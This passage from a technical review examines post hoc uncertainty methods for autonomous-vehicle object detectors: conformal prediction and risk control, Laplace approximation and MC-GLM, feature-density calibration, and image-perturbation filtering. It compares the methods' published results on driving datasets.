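$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

For the eight toy boxes with a known error, *k* is 2.39. It widens the average 90% range from 1.6 m to 3.9 m and raises coverage from six boxes to seven. The earlier stretch of 22% covered the same seven boxes with much narrower ranges. The formula gives a larger factor because it squares the errors, and box 4's error is six standard deviations. Without that box, *k* would be 1.17.

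A more flexible correction applies isotonic regression to the variances. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) first divide each error and each predicted uncertainty by the box's width or height, so that large boxes do not dominate the fit. Their detector learned to predict variances during training, so only the correction is post hoc.

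### What recalibration cannot do

A global temperature never changes the order of the scores. In the toy set, detection 4 has a score of 0.87 and is misplaced, while detection 5 has 0.86 and is correct. Detection 4 ranks higher at every temperature, and the AUROC stays at 0.71. Separate temperatures for each class can change the order between classes, but not within a class. With a temperature of 2 for pedestrians and 1 for cars, a pedestrian with a score of 0.95 drops below a car with 0.90.

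Recalibration also cannot add an object that the detector missed, such as the pedestrian behind the van. It may raise a weak detection's score above the threshold, but developers could get the same object list by lowering the threshold on the original score. It cannot produce a box variance if the detector does not output one.

Finally, the vehicle applies the same correction to every input. Beemelmanns and colleagues say this is why ordinary recalibration fails under distribution shift. Refitting the correction in the new condition can repair the scores but not the boxes. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, cite a test by Kuzucu and colleagues on images with artificial fog. Isotonic regression cut the localisation-aware calibration error from 18.5% to 10.0%, but the fog still made the detector place its boxes less accurately.

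### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction can give every box a range, even if the detector states no uncertainty at all. "Split" means that developers set some labelled data aside to measure errors. Suppose they have 999 held-out pedestrians whose boxes match a label, and want ranges for the distance with 90% coverage:

1. For each of the 999 boxes, calculate the difference between the reported and the true distance, ignoring the sign.
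2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7 m.
4. On the road, add 0.7 m to each side of every reported distance.

Developers sort *n* held-out errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the permitted miss rate. If that error is 0.7 m, a pedestrian reported at 24.1 m has an interval from 23.4 m to 24.8 m.

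To prove this, we add the unknown error of the next pedestrian to the 999 known ones, which makes 1,000. If nothing distinguishes the new pedestrian from the others, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. In that case it is no larger than the 900th smallest of the original 999, and the range contains the true distance. Ties between errors can only raise this probability.

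The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve, and the detector does not have to be accurate, although a poor detector will have wide ranges. But if all 999 pedestrians were in sunshine and the next one is in snow, the new error is more likely to be among the largest, and the guarantee no longer holds.

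The method also needs enough data for the chosen coverage. The eight boxes in the toy example cannot support a 90% range, because 90% of nine is 8.1, which rounds up to nine, and there are only eight errors. A 99.9% range needs at least 999 boxes, and with exactly 999, the largest error alone sets the width.

A flat box in an image has four sides, and the planner needs all four to be within their ranges at once. If each side had its own 90% range, up to 40% of boxes could have at least one side outside. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% equally among the sides, leaving 2.5% for each. With 999 boxes, developers take the 975th smallest error for each side. The chance that at least one side is outside its range is then at most four times 2.5%, or 10%, however the errors depend on one another. A three-dimensional box is described by seven numbers, so developers would take the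 986th smallest error for each.

The correction is cautious because the sides of a box tend to be wrong together. Ries and colleagues allowed a 10% error rate for each side, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. On three driving datasets, their fixed-width ranges contained all four sides in 72% to 75% of cases, compared with the roughly 66% expected if the errors were independent. A safety case that called these "90% ranges" would overstate how often they contain the whole box. Timans and colleagues use a less cautious correction that accounts for how the four errors vary together, which gives narrower ranges.

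### Fixed and scaled ranges

A fixed range does not distinguish doubtful boxes from reliable ones. In the worked example, the safety case required the vehicle to flag 90% of the boxes that were more than 50 cm out of place. If every box has a range of ±0.7 m, a rule that flags ranges wider than 50 cm flags every box, and the car slows down for all of them.

To make the ranges differ, developers can divide each held-out error by some measure of difficulty *u* before sorting. If *Q* is the selected value, the range for a new prediction *ŷ* is

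$$\hat y \pm Q\,u$$

The guarantee holds for any positive *u* that developers choose beforehand, although a poor choice makes the ranges needlessly wide. An output-only method could use the size of the box as *u*. Ries and colleagues used the standard deviations their network learned in training, and compared the results with fixed ranges on KITTI, BDD100K and CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes.

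Scaling made the ranges tighter. The average overlap between the true box and the outer edge of the range rose from 43% to 46% on BDD100K and from 75% to 80% on KITTI. Some of the tightening came from lower coverage, which fell by two or three percentage points on each dataset but stayed above the guaranteed 60%. The interval score, a proper scoring rule that penalises both width and misses, still improved by 8% to 18%. Most of the benefit came from the uncorrected standard deviations, and correcting them with isotonic regression added little.

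The detector tested on CODA was trained on BDD100K, and coverage on CODA stayed above 60% too. This is expected in theory, because the held-out errors also came from CODA. The guarantee requires the held-out data, but not the training data, to resemble the data in use. The test therefore does not show what happens when developers measure errors in one place and the cars drive in another.

### Carrying class uncertainty into the box

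Detectors typically make different errors on cars than on pedestrians, so developers may want a separate range for each class. The vehicle would then have to choose the range using the detector's predicted class, which may be wrong. Timans and colleagues solve this problem in two steps.

One method first calculates a set of plausible classes for each detection. For each class, it uses held-out objects of that class to find a probability threshold that the true class reaches for 99% of them. A new detection's set contains every class whose probability reaches its own threshold. The method then looks up the box margin for each class in the set and uses the widest. If the set is "pedestrian or bicycle", and the margins are 12 pixels for pedestrians and 18 for bicycles, the box gets a margin of 18 pixels.

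Timans and colleagues multiply the two guarantees, 99% and 90%, to get 89.1% for class and box together. This assumes that the two errors are independent. Ries and colleagues object that occlusion and distance make both the class and the box harder to predict, but they show that the product is still a valid lower bound if the two successes tend to occur together. The dispute has little practical effect here, because the two permitted miss rates add up to 11%, which guarantees at least 89% with no assumption about how the errors are related.

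The experiments used detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on COCO and two driving datasets. The class sets contained no more than about four labels on average, and the box ranges reached the 90% target. Ranges taken directly from an ensemble of five detectors contained the whole box for only 21% of COCO objects, and those from a network trained to output variances did so for 8%. Fixed conformal ranges reached 88%, but they were 55 pixels wide on average, compared with 12 for the ensemble and 7 for the variance network.

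On BDD100K, the coverage of the box ranges depended strongly on the size of the object in the image:

| Type of range | Average width | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (output-only) | 51 pixels | 91% | 99.9% | 97% | 77% |
| From trained limits (add-on) | 52 pixels | 91% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Scaled by an ensemble (not post hoc) | 64 pixels | 91% | 87% | 90% | 93% |

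All three versions meet the target on average, but with fixed ranges, nearly a quarter of the large objects fall outside them. Objects that appear large are often the closest, which leaves the car the least time to correct an error about them. The version that works best for large objects replaces the original box with an average from five detectors, so a manufacturer that wants to keep its validated boxes cannot use it.

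### Risk control for missed objects

These guarantees apply only to objects the detector finds. Timans and colleagues discard detections with a score below 0.5 and measure errors only on boxes that overlap a label by at least half. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and its ranges are right for 90% of those, only 72% of all pedestrians have a correct range.

Conformal risk control can include the missing ones. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a range contains the true value with any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as a setting becomes more cautious. For missed objects, the setting is the score threshold *τ*, and the loss *L* is the share of labelled objects in an image that have no matching detection above it. With *n* held-out images, developers choose the highest threshold for which

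$$\frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 counts the next image as if the detector missed every object in it. With 999 images and a limit of 5%, the losses can total at most 49. If the images are exchangeable, the expected share of missed objects in the next image is then at most 5%.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends this to three settings: the score threshold, the margin around each box and the size of the class set. The method sets the threshold first because it determines which boxes are kept. The threshold used in operation is slightly more cautious than the one used to calculate the margins, so the final list contains at least as many boxes as that calculation did. This makes it possible to prove a guarantee for all the steps with one held-out dataset. Developers must fix the error limits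 before they look at the data.

Tests on COCO used 2,500 images to choose the method's settings and another 2,500 to check them. The error limits were 2% for the number of boxes, 5% for position and 5% for class. In the best configurations with the detector DETR, the combined error for position and class stayed at or below the permitted 10%. The sides of the boxes had to grow by 58% on average to contain whole objects, but by only 6% to cover an average of 95% of an object's area.

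The small margins and the small class sets came from different configurations. They depend on how the method pairs true objects with detections:

| Pairing | Average growth in box size | Average number of classes in the set |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 times | 44 |
| By class | 15 times | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of both | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

A planner could do little with a pedestrian who might belong to any of 44 classes, or with a box 15 times too wide.

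The method's treatment of missed objects is also weaker than it first appears. The first step checks only that there are enough boxes, so an image with three pedestrians passes even if its three boxes are all on a hedge. The later steps use position, but they allow several true objects to share one box, so two pedestrians can count as covered when the planner has only one object in its list. False detections do not count against the method, and it kept 19 to 26 boxes per image.

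Taylor and colleagues repeated the experiment with another detector, YOLOv8x, and their results show that meeting the guarantee is weak evidence that the software works correctly. They closely matched the published number of boxes, but their boxes grew by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 4.5 in the original paper. They traced the difference to a probable fault in the published code, which misplaces boxes when it processes several images together. The fault lowered the detector's benchmark score from 45.1 to 10.7. The original paper's combined error still stayed within the 10% limit because the method enlarged the boxes enough to compensate. Developers should therefore check how much the method enlarges the boxes as well as its coverage.

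### Separate thresholds for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues also applied risk control to driving images. They kept YOLOv8x frozen and set a limit of 20% on the average share of missed objects. They tested it on DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow. With one threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. When they chose a threshold for each condition, it missed about 19% in all four, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image.

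The tradeoff between missed objects and false alarms was much worse at night. On BDD100K, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought this back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than any planner could treat as obstacles.

A stricter limit may be impossible to meet. Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching detection even at a score of 0.001, so no threshold could reduce the misses to 10%. Risk control can reveal this problem during development, but only a better detector or another sensor can solve it. The vehicle also has to identify the weather to choose the right threshold, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not identify fog.

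Taylor and colleagues propose choosing directly how many false alarms, *λ*, avoiding one miss is worth. The vehicle should then keep a detection when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + *λ*), which is the braking rule from earlier in another form. With *λ* = 10, the threshold is 9.1%. When misses and false alarms were weighted this way, separate thresholds for each kind of weather were no better than a single one. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, but theirs were too low in fog, where 17% of the detections near the 9.1% threshold were real. The rule also gives no guarantee on misses, though they plan to add one through risk control.

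### Average coverage and the individual pedestrian

A conformal guarantee holds on average over all the objects a car might meet. As Andéol and colleagues note, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. A child close to the car may belong to a group with 77% coverage even when overall coverage is 91%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out datasets that developers might have collected, but they collect one and install the result in every car. With about 1,000 boxes, Timans and colleagues expect actual coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. With 10,000 boxes, the range narrows to within half a percentage point of the target. To be 95% confident that their own ranges reach 90% coverage, developers with 999 boxes should take about the 915th smallest error instead of the 900th. *Learn then Test* offers the same kind of protection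 for a threshold.

Developers can improve coverage for a group by choosing its ranges from that group's errors alone. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 held-out samples per class. Five classes, three distance bands, four kinds of weather, and day or night make 120 groups, so 1,000 samples for each group would take 120,000 boxes. BDD100K has over 700,000 labelled cars but only 3,023 motorcycles. Splitting the motorcycles among the 24 combinations of distance, weather and light leaves about 126 per group on average, before subtracting those the detector misses. Even with separate ranges for each group, the guarantee holds only on average within the group.

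Developers therefore have to choose a few groups, again based on the hazards in the safety case. Nearby pedestrians should have their own ranges, even if this means combining several kinds of vehicle into one group.

### Consecutive frames

The experiments above measure coverage on single images, but the same pedestrian appears in many frames as a car approaches. These frames are not independent, so 999 held-out boxes from only 20 pedestrians are not exchangeable with the box of a new pedestrian.

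One remedy is to take a single random box from each drive. With one box from each of the 67 nuScenes scenes in the earlier test, the 90% range would use the 62nd smallest error. That range would hold for a random object from a new scene if the scenes are exchangeable. A 99% range would require at least 99 scenes.

Dependence between frames also matters on the road, because a 90% guarantee can hold even if the range is wrong in every frame for one pedestrian in ten.

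To get a range that holds throughout an approach to a pedestrian, developers can treat each approach as one case. They record 999 separate approaches, find the largest error in each, and set the range using the 900th smallest of those errors. The range then contains the true position from start to finish in 90% of approaches, if the next approach is exchangeable with the recorded ones. These ranges will be wider than ranges calibrated on single boxes, and recording 999 approaches takes far more driving than collecting 999 boxes. Developers also need a rule for frames where the detector misses the pedestrian and outputs no box. If they count a missed frame as an infinite error, and more than a tenth of approaches contain one, no finite range can reach 90%.

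## Post hoc methods that use the detector's weights and features

A scaled conformal range needs a measure of difficulty that separates doubtful boxes from reliable ones, and a frozen detector's outputs may not contain one. Developers can instead estimate how tightly the training data constrain the network's weights, or measure how closely an object's features resemble those of the training examples. They can also alter the image slightly and check whether the detection changes.

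### Trained weights as a peak

Training adjusts the detector's weights to minimise the loss, a number that measures how badly the detector's output fits the labels and usually includes a small penalty on large weights. Slightly different weights would fit the training data almost as well. The training data determine a pedestrian's estimated position well if those weights would give almost the same position, but the estimate is uncertain if they would shift it by a metre.

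The Laplace approximation puts a number on this kind of epistemic uncertainty. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, trace it to the 18th century and argue that it is cheap enough for modern networks. Given training data *D*, the probability of a set of weights *θ* is proportional to e to the power of minus the loss *L*(*θ*). The trained weights *θ*\* have the lowest loss, so they are at the peak of this probability. Near the peak, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl and the probability like a bell curve:

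$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta^*, \Sigma), \quad \Sigma = H^{-1}$$

The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights change. The weaker this curvature, the wider the range of weights that fit the data and the wider the spread *Σ*.

The Laplace approximation covers only weights near one peak. Training from other starting values might have led to a different peak that fits equally well. The approximation would miss that peak, but an ensemble could reveal it.

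### From weights to boxes

To convert the spread of the weights into a spread for a box, developers need the Jacobian *J*, a table of how much each box value changes when each weight changes slightly. They replace the network with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta^*) + J(x)\,(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad \text{covariance of the box values} = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}$$

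The weight changes average to zero, so the average prediction is the original box, and the method only adds an uncertainty to it.

Suppose a detector had only two weights. The first affects its output on nearly every training frame, so the data constrain it to a standard deviation of 0.01. The second affects few frames and has a standard deviation of 0.5. For an ordinary car, the reported distance changes by 3 m per unit of the first weight and 0.1 m per unit of the second. The standard deviation of the distance is then √(3² × 0.01² + 0.1² × 0.5²), or about 6 cm. For a street sweeper, the distance changes by 1 m per unit of the first weight and 2 m per unit of the second, which gives a standard deviation of about 1 m. The sweeper's distance is more uncertain because it depends heavily on the weight that the training data barely constrain.

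Drawing random weights from the bell curve and running the full network with each set often works badly. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) show why in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. The bell curve extends to weights that do not fit the training data, and a few such draws can produce extremely wrong predictions. The usual way of estimating the curvature also treats the network as linear in its weights, so they argue that predictions should be made with the same linear approximation.

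A small regression test by Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) supports using linearised predictions. The test used *laplax*, a software package for Laplace approximations. With the full curvature matrix, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was between 0.51 and 1.44 for linearised predictions, depending on the tuning, and between 2.12 and 4.36 for random draws through the full network.

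### Curvature for millions of weights

CenterPoint, the LiDAR detector that Zhang and colleagues tested, takes up 35 MB. At four bytes per weight, that is almost nine million weights, and the full Hessian would fill about 300 terabytes. Developers usually shrink it in several steps:

- They calculate the curvature from first derivatives alone, which avoids expensive second derivatives and ensures that no direction has negative curvature.
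- They ignore connections between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer.
- They write each block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the values that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) approximates each layer's block of the curvature matrix as the Kronecker product of two small matrices. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so its full block would have 4.3 billion entries. The two small matrices have 131,072 entries together, and a computer can invert each one separately.

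An option that needs less computation keeps only the diagonal, with one number per weight, which ignores how errors in different weights offset each other. Another treats only the last layer as uncertain, which is the default in the software by Daxberger and colleagues. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image-generating networks, warns that this omits the contribution of earlier layers and can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. The same could happen in a detector if its early layers misrepresent the shape of an unfamiliar vehicle.

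### The size of the spread

The result also depends on the prior, an assumption about how large the weights are likely to be before considering the training data. Developers have to tune the prior, and even then the spread can be far too small. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) trained a network of 2,701 weights on a noisy curve. Linearised ranges meant to cover 95% of held-out points covered about 75% with 100 training points and about 40% with 1,000.

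One cause was that the standard formula sums the loss over all training points, so the spread of the weights shrinks as the data grow. Another was that the calculation kept only 50 directions of weight change. Averaging the loss instead of summing it stops the spread from shrinking, and a few directions were then enough to reach the target coverage.

Some shrinkage is correct because more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains, so Daxberger and colleagues add a noise variance *σ*² to *JΣJ*ᵀ to get a range meant to contain the true position. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave noise out, so their uncertainty cannot be used to give such a range without further calibration.

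### One backward pass per box value

Several groups had already applied the Laplace approximation to detectors. In *Laplace Approximation with Diagonalized Hessian for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Gui, Zhao and colleagues combined a diagonal Hessian with linearised predictions for driving scenes and reported faster inference. In *Laplace Approximation Based Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in 3D Object Detection*, Yun and Liu (2023) adapted the approximation to 3D detectors, where it gave better uncertainty estimates on KITTI than dropout sampling or an ensemble.

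Computing the Jacobian, which describes how each box value depends on the network's weights, is the slow step on the road. One forward pass through the network produces all the boxes, but the Jacobian needs a separate backward pass for each box value, working back through the network from that value. A CenterPoint box has nine values, and the detector reported 97.3 boxes per frame on average, so the exact method takes about 876 backward passes per frame. Zhang and colleagues measured 10,636 ms for this, and they criticise a later method by Gui and others (2022) for the same reason.

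### MC-GLM

Zhang and colleagues' method, MC-GLM (Monte Carlo generalised linearised model), avoids calculating the whole Jacobian. It draws random weight changes *η* from the bell curve. For each draw, *Jη* is the resulting change in every box value, and one extra forward pass estimates it for all boxes together. The covariance of *Jη* is exactly *JΣJ*ᵀ, so the method can estimate it from many draws.

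Before deployment, developers run the training data through the detector and store the KFAC matrices. In the vehicle, the software then processes each frame as follows:

1. Run the detector with its original weights and keep the boxes *z*₀ = *f*(*x*; *θ*\*).
2. Draw a random weight change *η* from the stored curvature.
3. Add a tiny fraction *ε* of it to the weights, run the detector again and record the new boxes *z* = *f*(*x*; *θ*\* + *εη*).
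4. Calculate *u* = (*z* − *z*₀)/*ε*, which estimates *Jη*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are *k* such estimates.
6. For each box, calculate the covariance of its *k* estimates:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i-\bar u)(u_i-\bar u)^{\top}$$

The planner still receives the boxes from step 1. The number of passes is *k* + 1, regardless of how many boxes the frame contains. The general idea appeared earlier in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), which describes linearised predictions from a small number of random weight changes and reports that far fewer changes than classes are enough for classification.

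Zhang and colleagues tested CenterPoint on nuScenes with *k* = 10 and *ε* = 10⁻⁷. MC-GLM took 542 ms per frame, about a twentieth of the exact method's time and close to the 525 ms that dropout sampling took. This is still slow for a LiDAR that delivers a frame every 100 ms, because five more frames arrive before the first frame's uncertainty is ready.

The method could probably run faster. In the main test, the stored curvature covered only the detector's head, the final layers, which produce the boxes. The earlier layers therefore give the same result in every pass, so a vehicle could run them once and repeat only the head. The test seems to have repeated the whole network, since each pass took about 50 ms.

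Using only ten draws also adds error. Even with a perfect linear approximation, the standard deviation estimated for a single box is typically off by about a quarter.

### Flags on accurate and inaccurate boxes

In the main result, the estimate flags 40% of inaccurate boxes as uncertain (P(uncertain|inaccurate) = 0.40), compared with 10% to 14% for the exact method and 9% to 10% for dropout sampling. The ranges cover two definitions of inaccuracy, an overlap below 0.4 and an above-average error in the box values. At the uncertainty threshold used, the estimate still misses 60% of inaccurate boxes, whereas the earlier worked example required it to flag 90% of badly misplaced boxes.

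How many accurate boxes the method flags matters as much. Zhang and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their three published measures, because the four combinations of accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain have to add up to 100%. The last column of the table gives the result:

| Method | Time per frame | Inaccurate boxes flagged | Accurate boxes flagged (derived) |
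|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 525 ms | 9–10% | about 6% |
| Exact linearised method | 10,636 ms | 10–14% | 31–33% |
| MC-GLM, curvature of the head | 542 ms | 40% | 36–37% |
| MC-GLM, curvature of the whole network | – | 33–34% | 25% |

With curvature for the head alone, MC-GLM flags inaccurate boxes only slightly more often than accurate ones. A monitor that flagged 37% of all boxes at random would do nearly as well. The exact method does worse than chance, since it flags accurate boxes at least twice as often as inaccurate ones. The high P(accurate|certain) of 0.92 to 0.95 is weak evidence in MC-GLM's favour, because more than nine in ten of all boxes were accurate.

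These figures apply to one threshold, the average uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also plot the measures for other thresholds and find that MC-GLM does better than both alternatives on P(uncertain|inaccurate) and P(accurate|certain). The comparison would be more useful at equal false-alarm rates, because a manufacturer would have to choose between the methods on that basis.

Curvature for the whole network separates accurate from inaccurate boxes better than curvature for the head alone. The share of accurate boxes flagged as uncertain falls from about 36% to 25%, while P(uncertain|inaccurate) falls less, from 0.40 to 0.33. Zhang and colleagues see diminishing returns beyond the head because of the second drop, but the better separation fits the warning that the last layers miss part of the uncertainty. For a 35 MB model, the stored curvature grows from 173 MB for the head to 651 MB for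 the whole network. Using the whole network also rules out the shortcut of repeating only the head.

The work before deployment is easier to reduce. Estimating the whole network's curvature from 5% of the training data instead of all of it left P(uncertain|inaccurate) almost unchanged, at 0.32 to 0.35.

### Step size and rounding error

MC-GLM approximates the exact method, so a good approximation should give similar flags, including the poor ones. Its score of 0.40 is a large departure. It also depends heavily on the step *ε*:

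| Step *ε* | Inaccurate boxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 10⁻³ | 1% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement at 10⁻⁷ to the network's curvature, because the network is closer to linear over a shorter step. This holds in exact arithmetic, but it would bring the result closer to the exact method's 10–14% rather than past that range to 40%. The number of random draws doesn't explain the gap either, because the score stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when they raised *k* to 30.

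Rounding error is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this. Suppose a full weight change would move a pedestrian's box at 24.1 m by 1.2 m. With a step of 10⁻³, the box moves by 1.2 mm, and dividing by the step recovers 1.2 m. With a step of 10⁻⁷, the box should move by 0.00012 mm, but the smallest change that the common 32-bit number format can represent near 24.1 m is about 0.0019 mm, sixteen times as much. The computed movement is therefore either zero or one whole increment, and dividing by the step gives 0 m or 19 m. Values near zero have finer increments, but rounding also affects the calculations inside every layer.

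Uncertainties that are partly rounding noise could still correlate weakly with real errors. Distant objects have larger coordinates, which the computer rounds more coarsely, and detectors also tend to locate distant objects less accurately.

The result at 10⁻³ may have a different explanation. Almost no box was above the average uncertainty, which happens when a few enormous values pull the average up. If a perturbed pass returned the boxes in a different order, the software could subtract one car's position from another's. Dividing a gap of 5 m by 0.001 would then give 5,000 m. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they match the boxes from different passes.

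Developers could settle the question by calculating *Jη* without a finite step. Forward-mode automatic differentiation does this by computing the derivative alongside the ordinary calculation. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) uses it to get the output and the exact directional derivative in one forward pass. According to *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025), such a pass takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) found that finite differences worked about as well and ran slightly faster, but that forward mode was more numerically stable. Finite differences are therefore usable if the step is suitable, and a simpler check is to try steps of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ as well, since a sound estimate should hardly change between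 them.

Until someone has made these checks, a safety case should not rely on the figure of 0.40.

### Density of the detector's features

A post hoc method can also examine the network's internal description of an object. The detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* start with 900 object queries, each a list of 256 numbers that the network refines into a description of one possible object. The last layers calculate a class, a score and a box from each refined query. A refined query unlike any that the network produced for real objects in training suggests that the object or the conditions are unfamiliar.

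Beemelmanns and colleagues run the training data through the detector and collect the queries that matched real objects. For each class, they fit a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple bell curve into the distribution of those queries and can then give the density at any point. On the road, the software calculates how far the density of a new query lies above or below the average for the calibration data, in standard deviations. This number *d* adjusts the temperature *T* that rescales the score:

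$$T(d) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,d)\bigr)$$

Developers fit *T* and *s* on held-out data. The constant *γ*, 0.2 for scores, limits the adjustment to 20% in either direction. If *T* is 1.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.88 for an object of average familiarity and no lower than 0.84 for a completely unfamiliar one. A similar formula adjusts each box variance, with a *γ* of 0.3 for the camera detector and 0.15 for the LiDAR detector, so unfamiliarity can widen a standard deviation by at most 14% and 7%, respectively.

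The limit prevents extreme corrections, but it also lets a wrong, high-confidence box around a street sweeper keep nearly all of its confidence. A planner that needs a warning about unfamiliar objects would do better to receive *d* itself.

The tests used nuScenes, versions of it with artificial corruptions such as snow, fog and darkness, and a transfer from Boston to Singapore. Each cell below gives the error without correction, with an ordinary correction for each class, and with the density included. The ordinary corrections are isotonic regression for scores and variance scaling for positions.

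| Test | Calibration error of scores (D-ECE) | Miscalibration area of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, camera | 8.6 → 3.0 → 3.0% | 4.4 → 1.7 → 1.5% |
| Familiar data, LiDAR | 15.5 → 1.9 → 1.8% | 4.7 → 1.5 → 1.5% |
| Corrupted data, camera | 13.0 → 7.4 → 7.2% | 5.1 → 3.8 → 3.5% |
| Corrupted data, LiDAR | 22.5 → 7.1 → 6.9% | 6.4 → 5.3 → 4.0% |
| Boston to Singapore, camera | 10.1 → 5.1 → 3.6% | 10.1 → 8.6 → 8.4% |

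The density helps in every row, but the ordinary correction accounts for most of the improvement for scores, even on corrupted data. The density helps most clearly with scores in Singapore and with LiDAR positions in corrupted data.

The averages also hide conditions in which the density makes calibration worse. For the LiDAR detector in snow, it raised the calibration error of the scores from 7.4% to 9.0%, although it lowered the miscalibration area of the positions from 4.5% to 2.2%. When the corruption shifted the sensor's alignment, the density raised the miscalibration area from 7.6% to 8.9%, compared with 8.2% without any correction. A misaligned LiDAR probably still produces sharp, familiar-looking cars in the wrong place, so the density gives little warning of the error.

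Unlike a global temperature, a density-dependent one can change the order of the scores, so it could improve discrimination, but there is little evidence of that so far. Mean average precision, which depends on the order, rose from 38.3% to 38.4% for the camera detector and fell from 54.5% to 54.4% for the LiDAR detector.

The method is fast on a data-centre processor, where the flow took 9 ms and a Gaussian mixture, which describes the queries as a sum of bell curves, took 0.6 ms with nearly the same accuracy. However, a frozen detector that doesn't output box variances can use only the score correction.

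Features can also separate familiar from unfamiliar objects in LiDAR segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every point. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) uses Gaussian mixtures to do this and reports an AUROC of 0.91. But at the threshold that detects 95% of the unfamiliar points, the method also flags 40% of the familiar ones. Some of these false alarms are familiar objects that the network has misclassified, such as cyclists and poles. A planner would benefit from a warning about a misclassified cyclist, although the paper treats such flags as a shortcoming.

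A box can be wrong even when its features have a high density. The network may give a street sweeper almost the same 256 numbers as a truck, or it may misplace the box around a familiar-looking pedestrian because spray hides half of the body.

### Altered images

A third kind of method needs no access to the network's internals. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a reliable detection should survive a superficial change to the object. If recolouring a car from red to blue lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.2, the detector was relying on the colour.

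The method has a training step and an inference step, and only the inference step is post hoc. The software runs the detector, changes the hue, saturation or brightness of each detected object, and runs the detector again. It repeats this with several changes and calculates the variance of the score and of each of the four box values. The uncertainty is a weighted sum of the score's variance (75%) and the average variance of the box values (25%).

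They tested it with the image detector YOLOv8x on 1,484 street images and discarded detections whose uncertainty was above a limit:

| Score threshold | Uncertainty limit | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | none | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 |

At a score threshold of 0.25, the filter removed 32% of the false detections and kept 95% of the correct ones. The filter worked even better with a very low score threshold, finding 807 more objects than the plain detector at 0.25, with 30 fewer false detections. The variation therefore contains information that the score alone does not.

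The weights of 75% and 25% seem to come from a search on the same test images, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should. Sahu and colleagues recommend using separate calibration data in practice. The filter at 0.25 also discarded 163 real objects, which a vehicle would keep if it flagged uncertain detections instead of discarding them.

The separate training step retrained the detector on 97,778 images with recoloured objects, which raised its mean average precision from 0.384 to 0.407. A manufacturer with a frozen detector cannot use this step. The paper does not make clear whether the detector in the filtering test had been retrained this way, so the filtering result may differ for a detector without the retraining.

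The method ran at five frames per second on a data-centre processor. Colour changes work only for cameras and reveal only errors that depend on colour. A box that is always 1 m too far away would be equally wrong in every version of the image, so the method would assign it low uncertainty. Sahu and colleagues also suggest noise, cropping, flipping and rotation, but did not test them at inference.

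### What each method needs

| | Exact linearised method | MC-GLM | Feature density | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | read | read and temporarily change | none | none |
| Access to internal features | yes | no | yes | no |
| Training data | once, for the curvature | once; 5–10% may be enough | once, for the density | none |
| Labelled held-out data | to set the scale and threshold | to set the scale and threshold | to fit the correction | to set weights and threshold |
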